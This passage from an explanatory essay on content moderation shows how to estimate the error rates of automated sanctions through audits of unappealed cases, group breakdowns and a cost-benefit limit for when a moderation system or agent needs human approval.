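The Commission reported that platforms reversed about 30 percent of the contested decisions, or almost 50 million. Outside bodies rule for users more often. The Commission reported that these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, said in its first transparency report that it had ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions.

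These figures of 30, 52 and 75 percent are not platforms' overall error rates, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case than people who don't, and those who go on to an outside body after losing are a smaller and more determined group still. The Dublin figure also includes cases that the centre decided in users' favour by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. That is a reasonable penalty for not cooperating, but it doesn't show that the platform misjudged the post.

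A reversal rate can also improve while the service gets worse. An operator whose chatbot rejects every appeal has a reversal rate of zero.

Error rates need equal care, because they depend on what the operator divides by. SmarterArticles cites two figures from Meta. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month may have been mistakes. A more recent report puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta says it has reduced its mistakes since Kaplan wrote, but both figures could be true at once. If a platform removes 1 percent of all content and a tenth of those removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes 0.1 percent of all content, though a person whose photographs were removed cares about the share of removals that are mistakes.

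A three-month average can also hide a short spike in errors. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period at the end of 2025.

### Counting the errors that nobody appealed

To find its error rate, an operator has to examine sanctions that nobody contested. Suppose a platform imposes 10,000 sanctions. Users appeal against 500, and reviewers reverse 200. The reversal rate is 40 percent, while reversals make up 2 percent of all sanctions. The platform then draws 400 cases at random from the 9,500 that nobody appealed, and auditors find that 24 were wrong. That is 6 percent, so the uncontested cases probably contain about

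9,500 × 24/400 = 570

further errors. With the 200 reversals, this makes 770 errors, or 7.7 percent of all sanctions. Appeals corrected about a quarter of them. The other 570 people were wrongly punished and never told anyone, or at least never told the platform.

The figure of 570 is an estimate from a sample of 400 cases. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 24 errors in 400 runs from about 4.1 to 8.8 percent, which corresponds to between 390 and 830 hidden errors and a total error rate between 5.9 and 10.3 percent. The platform would have to audit about 2,000 cases to estimate the hidden rate to within one percentage point.

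The calculation also assumes that every reversal corrected a real error and that all 300 rejections of appeals were correct. If reviewers wrongly rejected 30 of those appeals, the total rises to 800 errors, or 8 percent. The platform can check for wrongful rejections by also auditing a sample of the failed appeals.

The auditors' accuracy matters more. If they miss one error in five, the true error rate among uncontested cases is 7.5 percent and the total about 9.1 percent. If they catch every error but also fault 2 percent of correct decisions, the true rate among uncontested cases is only about 4.1 percent and the total 5.9 percent. Two auditors should therefore judge each case without seeing the system's verdict or each other's, and a third should settle their disagreements. Auditors will disagree often about a rule whose meaning is disputed, such as one against insults, and the operator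 should publish how often they disagree next to the error rate.

The audit says nothing about violations that the system missed. Finding those takes a separate sample of posts that it left up.

### People who appeal less

Some people are less likely to appeal because they write the platform's language badly, have no free evening or expect to lose. If the system also makes more mistakes about them, the reversal rate may give no sign of it. Suppose the 10,000 sanctions fell on two groups of users:

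| | Writing in their first language | Writing in a second language |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals | 460 | 40 |
| Reversals | 184 | 16 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Errors in the audit | 12 of 317 | 12 of 83 |
| Estimated errors in total | 469 | 299 |
| Error rate | 5.9% | 15% |

The two groups win the same share of their appeals, but the system is wrong about the second group two and a half times as often as about the first. Appeals correct 39 percent of the errors against the first group and 5 percent of those against the second.

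An audit that draws cases in proportion to each group's size will include few people from a small group. With 12 errors in 83 cases, the error rate among the second group's uncontested sanctions could plausibly be from 8 to 24 percent. The platform should draw more cases from such groups, at least 200 from each, and weight the results by each group's real size when it calculates the total.

The operator also has to identify the groups without prying. It can sort sanctions by the language of the post, the age of the account or the subject of the thread, which it already has, but it shouldn't guess anyone's ethnicity or religion from their posts. Members can volunteer that information for an audit, and the operator can keep it from the system that imposes sanctions.

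### When to narrow the system's powers

The tolerable error rate depends on the sanction. Let *B* be the benefit of acting at once in a case where the system is right, compared with waiting for a person, and let *H* be the harm of acting in a case where it is wrong. If a share *e* of its sanctions are wrong, letting it act alone does more good than harm only if

(1 − *e*)*B* > *eH*, or *e* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

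Suppose members think that wrongly hiding a post is nine times as bad as leaving an advert up overnight. The limit for hiding posts is then 1/10, or 10 percent. If they think that wrongly muting someone is 19 times as bad as letting an offender carry on until morning, the limit for mutes is 5 percent. If a wrongful ban is 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1 percent, and an audit of 400 cases is far too small to confirm a rate that low. The ratios are matters of opinion, so the people under the rules should help to set them. A fast appeal lowers *H* and so allows a higher error rate, but only for people who use it.

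If the 10,000 sanctions in the example are mutes, the whole range from 5.9 to 10.3 percent is above the limit for mutes, and the system should now need a person's approval to mute anyone. If they are hidden posts, the estimate of 7.7 percent is below the limit for hidden posts, but the top of the range is slightly above it. The system can keep hiding posts while the platform audits more cases.

The system shouldn't keep acting on its own against people who write in a second language, because its estimated error rate for them is 15 percent. Until a larger sample shows that the rate is below 10 percent, it should only flag their posts for a person to review. Some spammers will notice and switch languages, which will make more work for the staff, but otherwise the people the system misreads will continue to bear the burden of its errors.

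Pereira's forum has a stricter overall limit. Its members can withdraw the agent's mandate if more than 10 of the 200 decisions in a monthly sample are wrong. Pereira should narrow the agent's powers before errors reach that level. Suppose a sample contains eight errors, seven of them among 40 sales listings. The overall error rate is 4 percent, which is within the limit, but the rate for listings is 17.5 percent. She can immediately have the agent flag listings to a moderator instead of hiding them, and let it hide them again once it has judged a hundred new ones accurately enough.
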